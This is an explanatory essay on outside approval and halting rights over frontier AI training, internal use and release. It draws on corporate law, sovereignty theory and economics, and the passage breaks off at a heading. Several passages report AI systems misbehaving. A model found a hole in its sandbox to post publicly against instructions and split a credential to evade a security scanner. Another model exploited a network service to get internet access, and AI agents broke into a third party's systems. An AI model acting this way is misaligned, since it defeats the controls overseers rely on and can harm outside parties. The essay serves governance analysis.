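# Outside approval of frontier AI training and release decisions, and the independence of those who approve

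## What an approval right is and which decisions it can cover

An approval right means that someone else's decision may not go ahead until the holder of the right consents. Medicines regulators hold such rights over new drugs. In AI governance, the proposals concern the few companies, here called developers, that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A developer could not start a training run or release a model until a person or body other than its management had agreed. The holder of the right is called the approver. A halting right is similar, except that the decision goes ahead unless the holder stops it. A covered decision is a training, internal-use or release decision that is subject to either right.

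Developers currently make most of these decisions alone. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the largest of these on 28 August, after putting in place new safety requirements it had written itself. An outside approver with a right over training would have taken part in the decision to restart that run.

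### The decisions along the way

Training starts with pretraining, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. The developer commits a great deal of computing power before anyone can test the result, and it cannot easily undo this step. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer can end the risk from using a model by withdrawing it if it has been released, or by forbidding staff to use it if it hasn't, but that a trained model's weights stay on a server where somebody may steal them, even if training never resumes.

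Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program strengthens whatever scored well. The tasks now include writing code and operating software, so the model acts on computers before its training ends. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service to gain limited internet access, which the company had meant to block. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

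Someone could approve or reject a run of this sort at many points. A week after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An approval right over training can likewise apply to stages within a run as well as to its start.

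Internal use, or internal deployment, comes next. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal use can last weeks or months. Their example is Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that its developer, Anthropic, had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

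During that period the developer also decides how much the model is allowed to access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's behaviour that could block internal use, then restricted use before staff could run the model more widely as a coding agent. Internal use at OpenAI can give a model access to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. Each expansion of access can look like a change of settings, and an approval right that listed only "training" and "release" would not cover it.

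Public release comes last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review, which the company runs itself, before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Why release is a late place to stand

Safety checks before sale suit cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer. METR argues that a powerful model is different because just having it on a company's servers, or letting staff use it, can endanger people who never touch it. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, including during training. A test just before release comes too late for all of these dangers, though METR still thinks such tests are necessary.

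OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long periods and put into limited internal use. In one evaluation, the model competed in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for a post on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub. In another case, it split an access credential into two fragments so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

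An approver with power only over release would have had nothing to decide at any point in that episode. The GitHub post did little damage, so it is better evidence that harm can occur before release than that such harm can be catastrophic. The Hugging Face break-in, which also happened during a test, did harm a third party.

Like the old product model, the law focuses on release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper from January 2026, finds that legal duties attach mainly when a developer releases a system to outsiders, and that little disclosure is required about internal development and use. Companies' own safety policies often cover development too. Of the twelve policies reviewed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for deployment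 only, while Magic and NVIDIA had them for development only.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that stopping models at release can do harm. If a company keeps its best model internal, the public sees only older ones, and society has less time to understand what is coming and react. This argument assumes that work inside the company continues while the release is delayed. An approver that could also delay training would not create the same gap between internal and public models, so the objection applies mainly to approval rights that cover only release.

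An approver who decides before pretraining has no model to test, and so lacks the test results that would be available at release. The approver has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do and the developer's promises about how it will contain the model. OpenAI concedes in its July account that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, even of an existing model. Approval of a training run therefore has to rest more on the safeguards around the run than on knowledge of the model.

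### Five powers that people confuse

Discussions of "oversight" run together several powers that differ a good deal in what they let the holder do.

The weakest power an outside body can have is the right to be informed. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not specify what information about internal deployments they must disclose, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Developers therefore have a large say in how much the state learns.

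A body that must be consulted gives its opinion before the decision, but the developer can ignore it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

The power to audit and publish lets an outsider inspect a developer's work and make its findings public. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give them access to model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A damning report may embarrass a developer into stopping, but this power alone cannot force it to stop.

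A right to halt is the power to stop a decision that is otherwise going ahead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, has a power of this kind over releases. A right to halt training also requires a working technical means of stopping it. OpenAI says its "control room" can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but a halting right would be of little use if its holder could not get that instruction sent.

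A party has an approval right over a decision if the decision cannot go ahead without that party's consent. Developers already have internal approval steps. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", with OpenAI itself giving the approval.

### When the approver does not answer

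A right to halt and a right to approve give the same result when the approver reaches a clear decision on time, but different results when it doesn't.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 June. On 1 June it sends its evidence to an outside panel of five, which needs three votes to act. By the evening of 14 June, two members have voted for release and one against. The other two are waiting for test results that the developer promised but has not sent.

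On a five-member panel, two members vote to permit a model's release, one votes to stop it, and two do not vote. If the panel holds a halting right, it needs three votes to stop the release, so the model is released. If it holds an approval right, it needs three votes to permit the release, so the model is not released. The two rules give different results only when neither side reaches three votes, which could not happen if all five members voted.

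This changes each party's incentives. The developer gained from sending its results late under the halting right, but the same delay made it miss its launch date under the approval right. Vacant seats on the panel, or too few staff to read the file, have the same effects as late results.

Drafters can also make either right work much like the other. An approval right behaves like a halting right if a clause treats consent as given when the panel has not replied within 14 days. A clause that freezes the release until the panel has finished its review makes a halting right behave like an approval right. It helps to look for the deadline clause early when assessing such an arrangement.

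Treating an approver's silence as a refusal is the safer default where a wrong release is hard to undo, but it lets an approver block a model without giving reasons, and an overworked approver will delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. These drawbacks are smaller where a pause is brief and causes little disruption, and OpenAI has adopted the default for some alarms within its own training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

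### Charter, contract, statute

A company's shareholders vote on a limited set of matters, most importantly who the directors are. The directors, who together form the board, appoint the chief executive and supervise the managers who run the business daily. In an ordinary American company, the directors have a duty, broadly, to serve the interests of the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, which is also for-profit, they must balance those interests against a stated public purpose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. This form allows directors to turn down a profitable release, but it does not give anyone outside the company a veto.

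An outsider's power can come from the company's charter, the founding document that sets, among other things, who elects the directors. For example, Anthropic's charter lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. A charter binds management, but people with enough votes can amend it.

An approval right granted by contract is quicker to set up but easier to lose. The contract binds those who signed it, usually only they can enforce it, and it expires at the end of its term. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are contracts. Its safety committee's halting power also rests on a signed memorandum, though the other party is California's attorney general.

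A statute binds a developer whether or not it agrees, and a developer that wants the statute removed has to persuade a legislature or a court. Proposed government powers to block AI models would need a statutory basis.

A company's safety policy is none of these, because the company can rewrite it. All twelve policies in METR's count contained provisions for updating them. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the state can enforce the framework, but the developer still decides what it contains.

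### Testing independence

Whether an approver can say no to the developer and survive depends on five things:

- **Who appoints it.** Anthropic's founders took part in choosing the trust's first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought this could help preserve the company's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.
- **Who pays it.** Salaries are part of this, and so are staff, computing power, shares and the prospect of further work.
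- **Who can remove it.** At-will removal means dismissal for any reason, including disagreement with a decision. For-cause removal allows dismissal only on listed grounds such as misconduct or incapacity. A short term that the developer may decline to renew can have much the same effect as at-will removal, only more slowly.
- **Who controls the information.** An approver that sees only what the developer sends is judging the developer's account of the model.
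- **Who can amend or abolish the right.** Protection of a rule against repeal by the party it restrains is called entrenchment. Without it, a developer that loses a decision can change the rule and decide again.

The information test can give a mixed result, as it does for Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI therefore cannot suppress a result just because it is bad, but it keeps some control over how much of the evidence readers see. Mowshowitz also argues that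 the arrangement falls short of the embedded evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

The strength of an approval right does not depend on how independent its holder is. Under OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning, each run's safety argument goes to a group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜淑情 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This is a strict form of approval right because it requires unanimity. Its holders fail all five tests of independence, because OpenAI appoints them, pays them, can dismiss them, supplies their information and can rewrite the guidelines. The four outside assessors are more independent of OpenAI but have no veto.

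An approver can be independent of the developer but not of the government. No AI company could dismiss the head or cut the budget of a licensing agency created by statute and funded by taxes. But if a president can dismiss the head at will, the agency's refusal lasts only as long as the president tolerates it, and a government may have its own reasons to want a model released, such as military use or a race with another country. A private trust might be outside the president's control but still have members chosen by the company's founders. The five questions therefore need to be asked twice about any approver, once for the developer and once for the state.

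## Theories of sovereignty and the power to remove

A president who can dismiss an agency's head at will does not need a formal right to overrule the agency. Since the sixteenth century, political writers have argued about whether people have any authority of their own if someone else can remove them from office at will. Their examples were kings, viceroys and parliaments, and their subject was sovereignty, the highest authority in a state. The arguments concern the relation between whoever grants a power and whoever uses it. An approval right creates such a relation, although an AI developer is not a state and nobody proposes to make an approver sovereign over one.

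### Power on loan

The French jurist Jean Bodin, in *The six books of a common-weale* (1576), defined sovereignty as the highest, absolute and perpetual power over the citizens of a state. His argument depends mostly on the word "perpetual". He considered people who hold even absolute power for a set time, or until the giver wants it back, to be only "men put in trust, and keepers" of it. The giver still owns the power, like someone who lends out goods.

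Bodin's example of the senate of Milan, which governed for the king of Spain in his absence, comes close to an approval right. The senate could confirm or annul the ruler's own laws, and nobody could appeal against its decisions. Bodin thought this did not reduce the king's sovereignty, because the king had granted the power for his own convenience and could revoke it when he pleased. On his view, a panel with an unqualified veto over model releases would have no authority of its own if the developer could dismiss its members at will.

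Bodin held that even rulers whom nobody could punish were not sovereign if they had to hand their power back at the end of a term. His example was Cnidus, a Greek city whose citizens chose magistrates each year who never had to account for what they did, during the year or after it. He may be right about sovereignty, but this settles little about any particular decision. An approver with a secure one-year term would be a keeper of power, not a sovereign, in Bodin's sense, yet if it refused a release in the sixth month, the developer would have to wait or find some way round the rules.

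Bodin allows that a people can give up power permanently if they give it outright, without conditions and not as an office, as an owner makes a gift. An owner can also give away one field and keep the rest of the estate, though Bodin denied that a ruler could split sovereignty in this way. But a developer's control over its models is not sovereignty, and nothing in his argument prevents a developer from permanently giving up one kind of decision.

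### Whether the remover can act

Writing during the conflicts that led to the English Civil War, Thomas Hobbes, in *De Cive* (1642), asked a more practical question. Suppose a people elects a ruler for a limited time. Who is supreme depends on whether the people can still assemble:

- If they go home without arranging to meet again, they are no longer a body that can act. The ruler's power is absolute and he may choose his successor.
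- If they have fixed a meeting for after his death, they still own the power and he only has the use of it.
- If they can also meet during his term, he is merely their chief officer, and they can remove him early.
- If they can meet only when he summons them, they have given everything away, even if he promised to summon them.

Hobbes compares the people to a king who appoints a deputy to govern while he sleeps. The king keeps his kingdom unless he needs the deputy's agreement to wake up.

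This test is useful for any body that is supposed to be able to dismiss someone. A trust may have the right to remove a developer's directors, but the trustees can hardly use it if they can meet only when those directors convene them. Trustees who can meet freely but learn about the company only from its management are only slightly more able to use it.

Hobbes's Roman example also suggests a way to weaken an approver without dismissing it. When the Romans lost patience with the dictator Fabius Maximus, they left him in office and gave his subordinate Minucius equal power. A developer could likewise set up a second panel and require consent from only one of the two.

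Hobbes extended the argument to limited kings in *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). A king with limited powers is not superior to those who can limit him, and anyone who has a superior is not sovereign. Sparta's kings led its armies, but Hobbes placed sovereignty in the ephors, the magistrates who could restrain them. He also thought an elected king who could appoint his successor was no longer elective. So the power to fill vacancies matters as well as the power to dismiss. A panel that chooses its own new members is in a stronger position than one whose seats the developer fills every three years.

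In *De Cive*, Hobbes argues that if a ruler keeps supreme power but promises away something he needs in order to rule, he cannot have meant to weaken that power, so the promise is void. A court need not treat a company's promises this way, but Hobbes is right that the powers a promisor keeps are evidence of how much it gave away. A developer that grants a veto but keeps the right to amend it has given away much less than the word "veto" suggests.

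### Government as a trust

John Locke agreed with Bodin and Hobbes that power can be held for somebody else, but concluded that its holder can be supreme even if others could remove it. In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the legislature is the supreme power for as long as the government stands. It holds that power in trust for certain ends, and the people may remove or alter it if it acts against them. The people's power is latent, because they can use it only once the government has dissolved.

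In Locke's theory, the people may remove a government only if it breaches their trust, whereas Bodin's king could take back delegated power whenever he chose. The modern counterpart is the difference between for-cause and at-will removal. How much this difference matters depends heavily on who decides whether a breach has occurred. Locke left that judgment to the people, so the beneficiaries of the trust could also enforce it. If a developer could decide that an approver's refusal was "misconduct", a for-cause clause would not protect the approver.

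Locke says that lawmakers can replace an executive at will if he has no share in making law. But if new laws need his consent, lawmakers can subordinate him only as far as he agrees. An approver whose consent is needed to change its own rules has the same protection. Locke also denies that the power to summon and dismiss a legislature makes the executive superior to it, since the executive holds that power in trust.

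### Tenure and pay

The *Federalist* essays (1787–88), which urged New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution, applied these ideas to appointment, pay and tenure. In No. 51, James Madison argued that the members of each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for their pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, for two reasons. Their work needs special qualifications, so the method of appointment should be the one that best finds qualified people. He also argued that judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

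In Federalist No. 78, Alexander Hamilton argued that temporary appointments would be fatal to judges' independence, whoever made them, because a judge who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. No. 79 adds that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", which is why the Constitution lets Congress raise a judge's salary but not lower it. Hamilton also defended the lack of any provision for removing judges who had become incapable, because a judge's personal and party enemies could exploit disputes about ability. For-cause removal clauses carry the same risk if they list "incapacity" without naming a neutral body to judge it.

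On this reasoning, a panellist appointed by the developer for life on fixed pay may be more independent than one appointed by a neutral body for a year, if the developer controls renewal. But the argument doesn't account for a developer that picks someone who already agrees with it. Madison expected a judge's sense of dependence to fade, but this panellist could favour the developer without feeling dependent on it, and secure tenure would then prevent others from removing them.

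Hamilton also conceded that judges control neither the army nor the budget and rely on the executive to carry out their judgments. Secure tenure and pay make it safer for an approver to refuse, but someone else still has to enforce the refusal.

### A limit without a superior

*The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), by the English legal philosopher John Austin, gives the classic legal argument that sovereignty cannot be limited. Austin defines a law as a command backed by a threat, and the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. On these definitions, no law can limit the sovereign, because the limit would be a command from someone higher, who would then be the real sovereign. This generalizes Hobbes's argument about limited kings.

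H. L. A. Hart replied in the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Austin had misunderstood what a legal limit can be. Some laws impose duties backed by punishment, while others give people powers and set the conditions for using them. Someone who signs a will without enough witnesses has disobeyed nobody, but the will is invalid. A constitution can limit a legislature in the same way, by making certain enactments invalid, without anyone above the legislature giving it orders. The highest lawmaker in a legal system can therefore lack the power to make some laws.

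For countries like the United States, where a constitution restricts every ordinary legislature, Austin placed sovereignty in the voters who elect the legislatures. Hart thought this gave up the original idea, since the bulk of society would then be habitually obeying itself. Voters also can act as a body only under rules about who may vote and how to count the votes, so those rules cannot all be commands from the voters.

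If Hart is right, a developer could lack the power to authorise a release without an approver's consent, even if the approver could not give the developer orders.

### The chamber that two houses could not abolish

An Australian dispute tested this kind of limit. In 1929 the Parliament of New South Wales added section 7A to the state's constitution to protect the Legislative Council, one of the parliament's two houses. A bill to abolish the Council could not go to the governor for royal assent, the last step in making a law, until a majority of those voting in a referendum had approved it. Subsection 6 applied the same requirement to any bill repealing section 7A.

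A new Parliament took office in 1930, with a government that wanted to repeal section 7A and abolish the Council. Both houses passed a bill for each purpose, and ministers intended to send the bills for assent without a referendum. Two members of the Council sued, and the case reached the High Court of Australia as *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1931). Justice Rich noted that the Council itself had introduced the bills, apparently trusting that they could not become law without the voters' approval.

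The case depended on subsection 6, because without it Parliament could have repealed section 7A by an ordinary vote and then abolished the Council by another. The government's barrister accepted the rest of the section as valid because Parliament could still have altered it. Queensland had already abolished its upper house in this way. Its constitution required a two-thirds majority in the upper house for changes to that house, but the requirement did not cover its own repeal, and Parliament repealed it in 1908. *Case Comment*, a note in the *McGill Law Journal*, points out that a simple majority in each house was enough when Queensland later abolished the upper house. Lawyers call the New South Wales device double entrenchment, because it protects both an institution and the rule that protects the institution.

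The High Court upheld section 7A by three votes to two. A British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions and powers if they passed such laws in the "manner and form" that existing law required. The majority held that a referendum was part of the required manner and form. Rich also reasoned that the voters had become part of the legislature for this one subject.

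Chief Justice Gavan Duffy dissented. He thought the authority that imposed a condition could remove it, and that the Parliament of 1929 could not reduce the powers of the Parliament of 1930. He also read "manner and form" as covering only what the legislature itself does, not the consent of people outside it. Under that reading, no outside veto of this type would have been binding.

The following year the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for the British Empire, confirmed the majority's result in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1932). It said that a repeal that received royal assent without a referendum "would not be a valid Act". Hart would later describe this sort of limit, in which a legislature fails to make law because it has not met the conditions for making it.

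The case does not prove that a supreme lawmaker can bind itself. New South Wales was bound because the British Parliament had passed the 1865 Act, and Rich said no analogy with the British Parliament was possible. Dixon, another High Court judge in the majority, considered what would happen if the British Parliament passed a similar clause. He thought courts would have to declare it unlawful to present a repeal for assent without the voters' approval. He left open what courts should do if the repeal had already received assent.

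Section 7A also had a gap. Members of the Council served for life, but the governor appointed them on the premier's advice, and the section did not stop a premier from asking for more. Premier Jack Lang sought as many as 70 new members to swamp the chamber. The governor refused several times, then agreed to 25 in November 1931. The referendum rule lasted, and when a later government asked voters to abolish the Council in 1961, about 58 per cent said no.

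### The same steps in a company's charter

Suppose a developer's charter has three clauses. The first bars the developer from releasing a frontier model without the consent of an outside panel. The second bars anyone from dismissing the panel's members. The third lets a majority of shareholders amend the charter.

Suppose the panel refuses a release. The developer then asks its shareholders to delete the first clause. They do so, and the developer releases the model. All the panel's members keep their seats and salaries, but they no longer have anything to approve.

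A fourth clause might forbid changes to the first two without the panel's consent. The shareholders can then do as Queensland did and delete the fourth clause first. To stop them, the fourth clause must also forbid changes to itself without the panel's consent. Even then, the developer may be able to add friendly members to the panel, as Lang tried to do with the Council, or move the model to another company whose charter has no such clauses. The drafters have to deal with each separately.

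Companies are in one respect easier to bind than parliaments. Like the New South Wales legislature and unlike the British Parliament, a company gets its powers from a statute, so the question of whether a supreme body can bind itself does not arise. The clause's force depends on whether courts will enforce it under the applicable company law, and at whose request. The people who sued in New South Wales were members of the threatened chamber, but the High Court limited the appeal to the constitutional questions and never decided whether they had a sufficient interest to bring the case. An approver would want the charter to settle in advance who can sue.

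In another respect, companies are harder to bind than legislatures. An invalid statute has little effect because courts and officials decline to apply it, but a model released without valid consent still works, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall them. The New South Wales injunction worked because it came before the bills reached the governor. An approver likewise needs to be able to go to court before a release, or to have technical control over the release.

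### Is the remover really in charge?

Bodin's argument suggests that whoever can remove the approver holds the real power. This rule works when one party can dismiss an approver at will, appoint a replacement the same day and get the consent it wants, but it works less well when no single party can do all three.

A panel with no members can neither block a release nor approve one. Dismissing every member therefore helps a developer avoid the need for approval only if the developer can also appoint replacements, or if the rules treat silence as consent.

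A power of removal that nobody has ever used is harder to assess. Bodin looked only at the terms of the grant. Charles IX of France gave his brother, the duke of Anjou, enormous powers as his lieutenant, but only "so long as it shall stand with our good pleasure", and for Bodin those words showed that the duke was not sovereign. But long disuse can make a power unavailable in practice even though its wording has not changed. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and one who did so now could hardly expect ministers to treat the refusal as routine.

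A record without dismissals is weak evidence of independence. The developer may be unable to face the consequences of dismissing the approver, or the approver may never have refused anything the developer cared about. Economists who study delegated authority treat the second possibility as a normal effect of a credible threat of dismissal. An approver that refused something valuable to the developer and kept its seat and powers would be better evidence.

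The power to remove can also be shared. If dismissing a panellist required the agreement of both the developer's board and a state's attorney general, Hobbes could rightly say that the two together are the panel's superior, but the developer could not dismiss anyone alone. Splitting the power protects the panel much less if the parties want the same thing. For example, two classes of shareholders who would both profit from a release are unlikely to restrain each other.

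### Who can change the rules of removal

Protecting an approver from removal raises the question of who can change the protection, and who can change the rules for changing it. In New South Wales, section 7A protected the Council, subsection 6 protected section 7A, and the Act of 1865 gave subsection 6 its force. The British Parliament could have repealed that Act. For a panel under a company charter, the chain might run from the charter to the shareholders, then to the company statute, the legislature and the constitution.

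Bodin, Hobbes and Austin all thought such a chain must end in a person or a body. Hart thought it ends in a practice, in which judges and other officials accept certain tests for what counts as law, which no higher lawmaker needs to have authorised. In the United States, the last legal step is a procedure with many participants. Changing the Constitution normally takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and even then no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

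Where the chain of removal powers ends matters less to an approver than where the developer loses control of it. If shareholders friendly to management can rewrite all the rules, the developer never loses control. If the next step requires legislation, the developer has to persuade legislators, who answer to other people, though the state can still change the rules.

### Can two parties share the last word?

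The case against sharing sovereignty starts from the possibility of disagreement. Bodin argued that if two princes have equal power, neither can command the other, so neither is sovereign. In *De Cive*, published the year England's king and Parliament went to war, Hobbes argued that if the parts of a mixed government agree, the subjects are no freer than under a single ruler, and if the parts disagree, the result is civil war.

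Applied to an AI developer, the argument that sovereignty is indivisible is most persuasive in an emergency. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a public model, the developer may want to replace it with a new model, which needs the panel's consent. The panel may think the new model is more dangerous and want the old one withdrawn, which it has no power to order. Each can block the other's remedy while the harm continues. If the rules let someone break the tie, that party has final authority. Otherwise the developer probably prevails, because it runs the servers. On the indivisible view, whoever prevails was in charge all along, even when authority seemed to be shared.

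Defenders of shared authority can reply that most disagreements are not like this. Locke described a legislature that needs the agreement of three parties: a hereditary ruler, an assembly of nobles and an assembly of elected representatives. When they fail to agree, the old law continues, which is usually tolerable. Modern editors introducing an extract from Bodin's *Six Books of the Commonwealth* for Cambridge University Press call his conclusion that sovereign authority cannot be divided "erroneous". In New South Wales, the houses, the Crown and the voters could abolish the Council together, and for three decades after *Trethowan* none of them could do it alone.

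The shared view is the better account of ordinary release decisions, because if the developer and the approver disagree, the new model is not released. The developer loses time and money, but neither party has to command the other. The view is weaker where delay itself causes harm. In those cases, the rules need to specify who decides, for how long, and who can declare an emergency. If the developer alone can declare one, it can end the approver's share of authority by doing so.

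## Economic models of delegated and shared authority

Bodin thought of any power that its giver can revoke as a loan. Economists have since modelled revocable authority, mostly between a boss and a subordinate in a firm, and asked how long the boss leaves it in place and who really makes the decisions in the meantime. A developer that needs an approver's consent resembles a subordinate who knows more about a project than the boss who has to approve it, but a developer that can dismiss its approver resembles the boss.

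### The better-informed party

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's executives, for example, have formal authority over its divisions but often approve whatever the divisions propose.

In their model, a subordinate looks for a project and recommends it to the boss. Each can spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she accepts the recommendation, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the subordinate's favourite is, on average, worth something to her too. The subordinate then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

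Suppose the approver is the boss, and the projects are two ways of releasing a model, one with more safeguards. Suppose also that the approver learns enough to judge for itself in 20 per cent of cases, and the developer in 90 per cent (both figures are invented). In that 20 per cent, the approver chooses the version it prefers. In another 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), it accepts the developer's version without being able to assess it. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither side knows enough, and the model is not released.

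The formal right changes the result in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. In the model, a developer that knew nothing would follow a well-informed approver's advice anyway, so the right matters only when both sides are informed and want different things. If they disagree half the time, that is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9 per cent of cases. More forceful wording in the charter would not change this figure, but doubling the approver's chance of being informed would double it to 18 per cent.

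An approver with too many files to read loses real authority while its formal powers stay the same. This can benefit a firm, because subordinates search harder for projects when they expect less interference. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss does best to take on more people than she can comfortably supervise. But they contrast this with situations such as embezzlement, where both sides already know what misconduct looks like and closer checking makes people behave better. Both effects apply to reviewing a release. A developer might put less thought into new safeguards if it expects the approver to overrule its choice, but it is less likely to hide a bad test result if somebody will check.

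Urgency has a similar effect to overload. When a product will soon be obsolete, a boss who loses profit while she investigates will investigate briefly or not at all. An approver with no stake in the profits would not feel this pressure directly, but a deadline after which silence counts as consent would have the same effect.

The prediction that an uninformed boss will approve proposals depends on her expecting the typical one to benefit her. Aghion and Tirole note an exception. If one of the plausible projects would harm her, and the subordinate can prove which one, she can withhold approval until he has ruled it out. An approver of AI releases can likewise refuse any release unless the developer supplies checkable evidence that it is safe. The approver then needs much less knowledge of its own, but it must be able to survive refusing many releases.

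A veto can also make information harder to get. In the model, a subordinate whose interests are far from his boss's tells her less if she can overrule him, because she would overrule him more often if she were better informed. By this logic, outside assessors who can only report their findings may hear more from a developer's staff than a panel that can block the release. A legal duty to disclose would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the developer would still decide how hard to look for problems with its model.

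### Decision rights on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a contract, charter or law can irrevocably give someone the right to make a decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that this cannot happen inside a firm. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top, and subordinates hold decision rights only as long as the boss lets them. The boss can promise not to interfere, but no court will enforce the promise. It therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that she keeps it only while she expects to gain more from continued cooperation than from breaking it today.

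Suppose a developer has promised its internal safety committee the final say on releases. Its reputation for keeping that promise is worth $50 million a year in easier hiring and customers' trust, and overruling the committee once would destroy that reputation permanently. If the developer discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the reputation is worth $500 million today, so it will honour a refusal that costs it $400 million and override one that costs $600 million. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide whether it survives might discount at 50 per cent a year. The same reputation would then be worth only $100 million, and the developer would override both refusals. Promises of this kind are therefore weakest during a race, when a safety committee is most likely to ask for delay.

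The boss's information helps her choose, but Baker and his co-authors show that it also affects how tempted she is to go back on a promise. A developer's management, for example, will usually have a revenue forecast for the model when the approver refuses.

Baker and his co-authors' model fits an internal safety committee or a panel under a charter that management's allies can amend. Aghion and Tirole's model is a better fit for an agency created by statute, because the developer cannot take back the agency's authority.

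### Whatever the contract leaves out

No charter or contract can list every decision that will come up. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract spells out, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to print a certain number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more.

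If a panel's contract does not mention a use of a model, such as licensing the weights to another company, the developer decides, because it owns the servers and the weights. A drafter could reverse this default by requiring the panel's consent for any change that the contract does not expressly exempt, but the panel would then have to handle many trivial requests.

Grossman and Hart also explain why an owner cannot easily promise to intervene only when it matters. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody specified in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable clause about when to use them. A developer that keeps a general power to act "in exceptional circumstances" has this problem even if it is sincere.

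Another part of their theory applies poorly to safety approvals. They assume that once the facts are known, the two parties can bargain freely, so they always reach the result that is best for them jointly, and ownership affects only how they split the gains. If a release were worth $1 billion to a developer, it could offer the holder of the veto $100 million to consent. Such a payment would be ordinary business between a printer and a publisher, but an approver who accepted it would be giving up other people's protection for money, and the bargain would be efficient only for the developer and the approver.

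*Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* has the same gap. It finds that the best arrangement gives control to the party with the highest stake in the decisions, but it considers only members of the organization, and many of the people whom a dangerous AI model could harm have no connection with its developer. The paper also finds that dividing control over several kinds of decision can work better than concentrating it, unless the decisions are complementary, meaning that the right choice on one depends on the choice made on another. Releasing a new model and withdrawing a flawed old one are complementary in an emergency, so a panel with power over releases alone may work less well than one with power over both.

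### When a veto adds nothing

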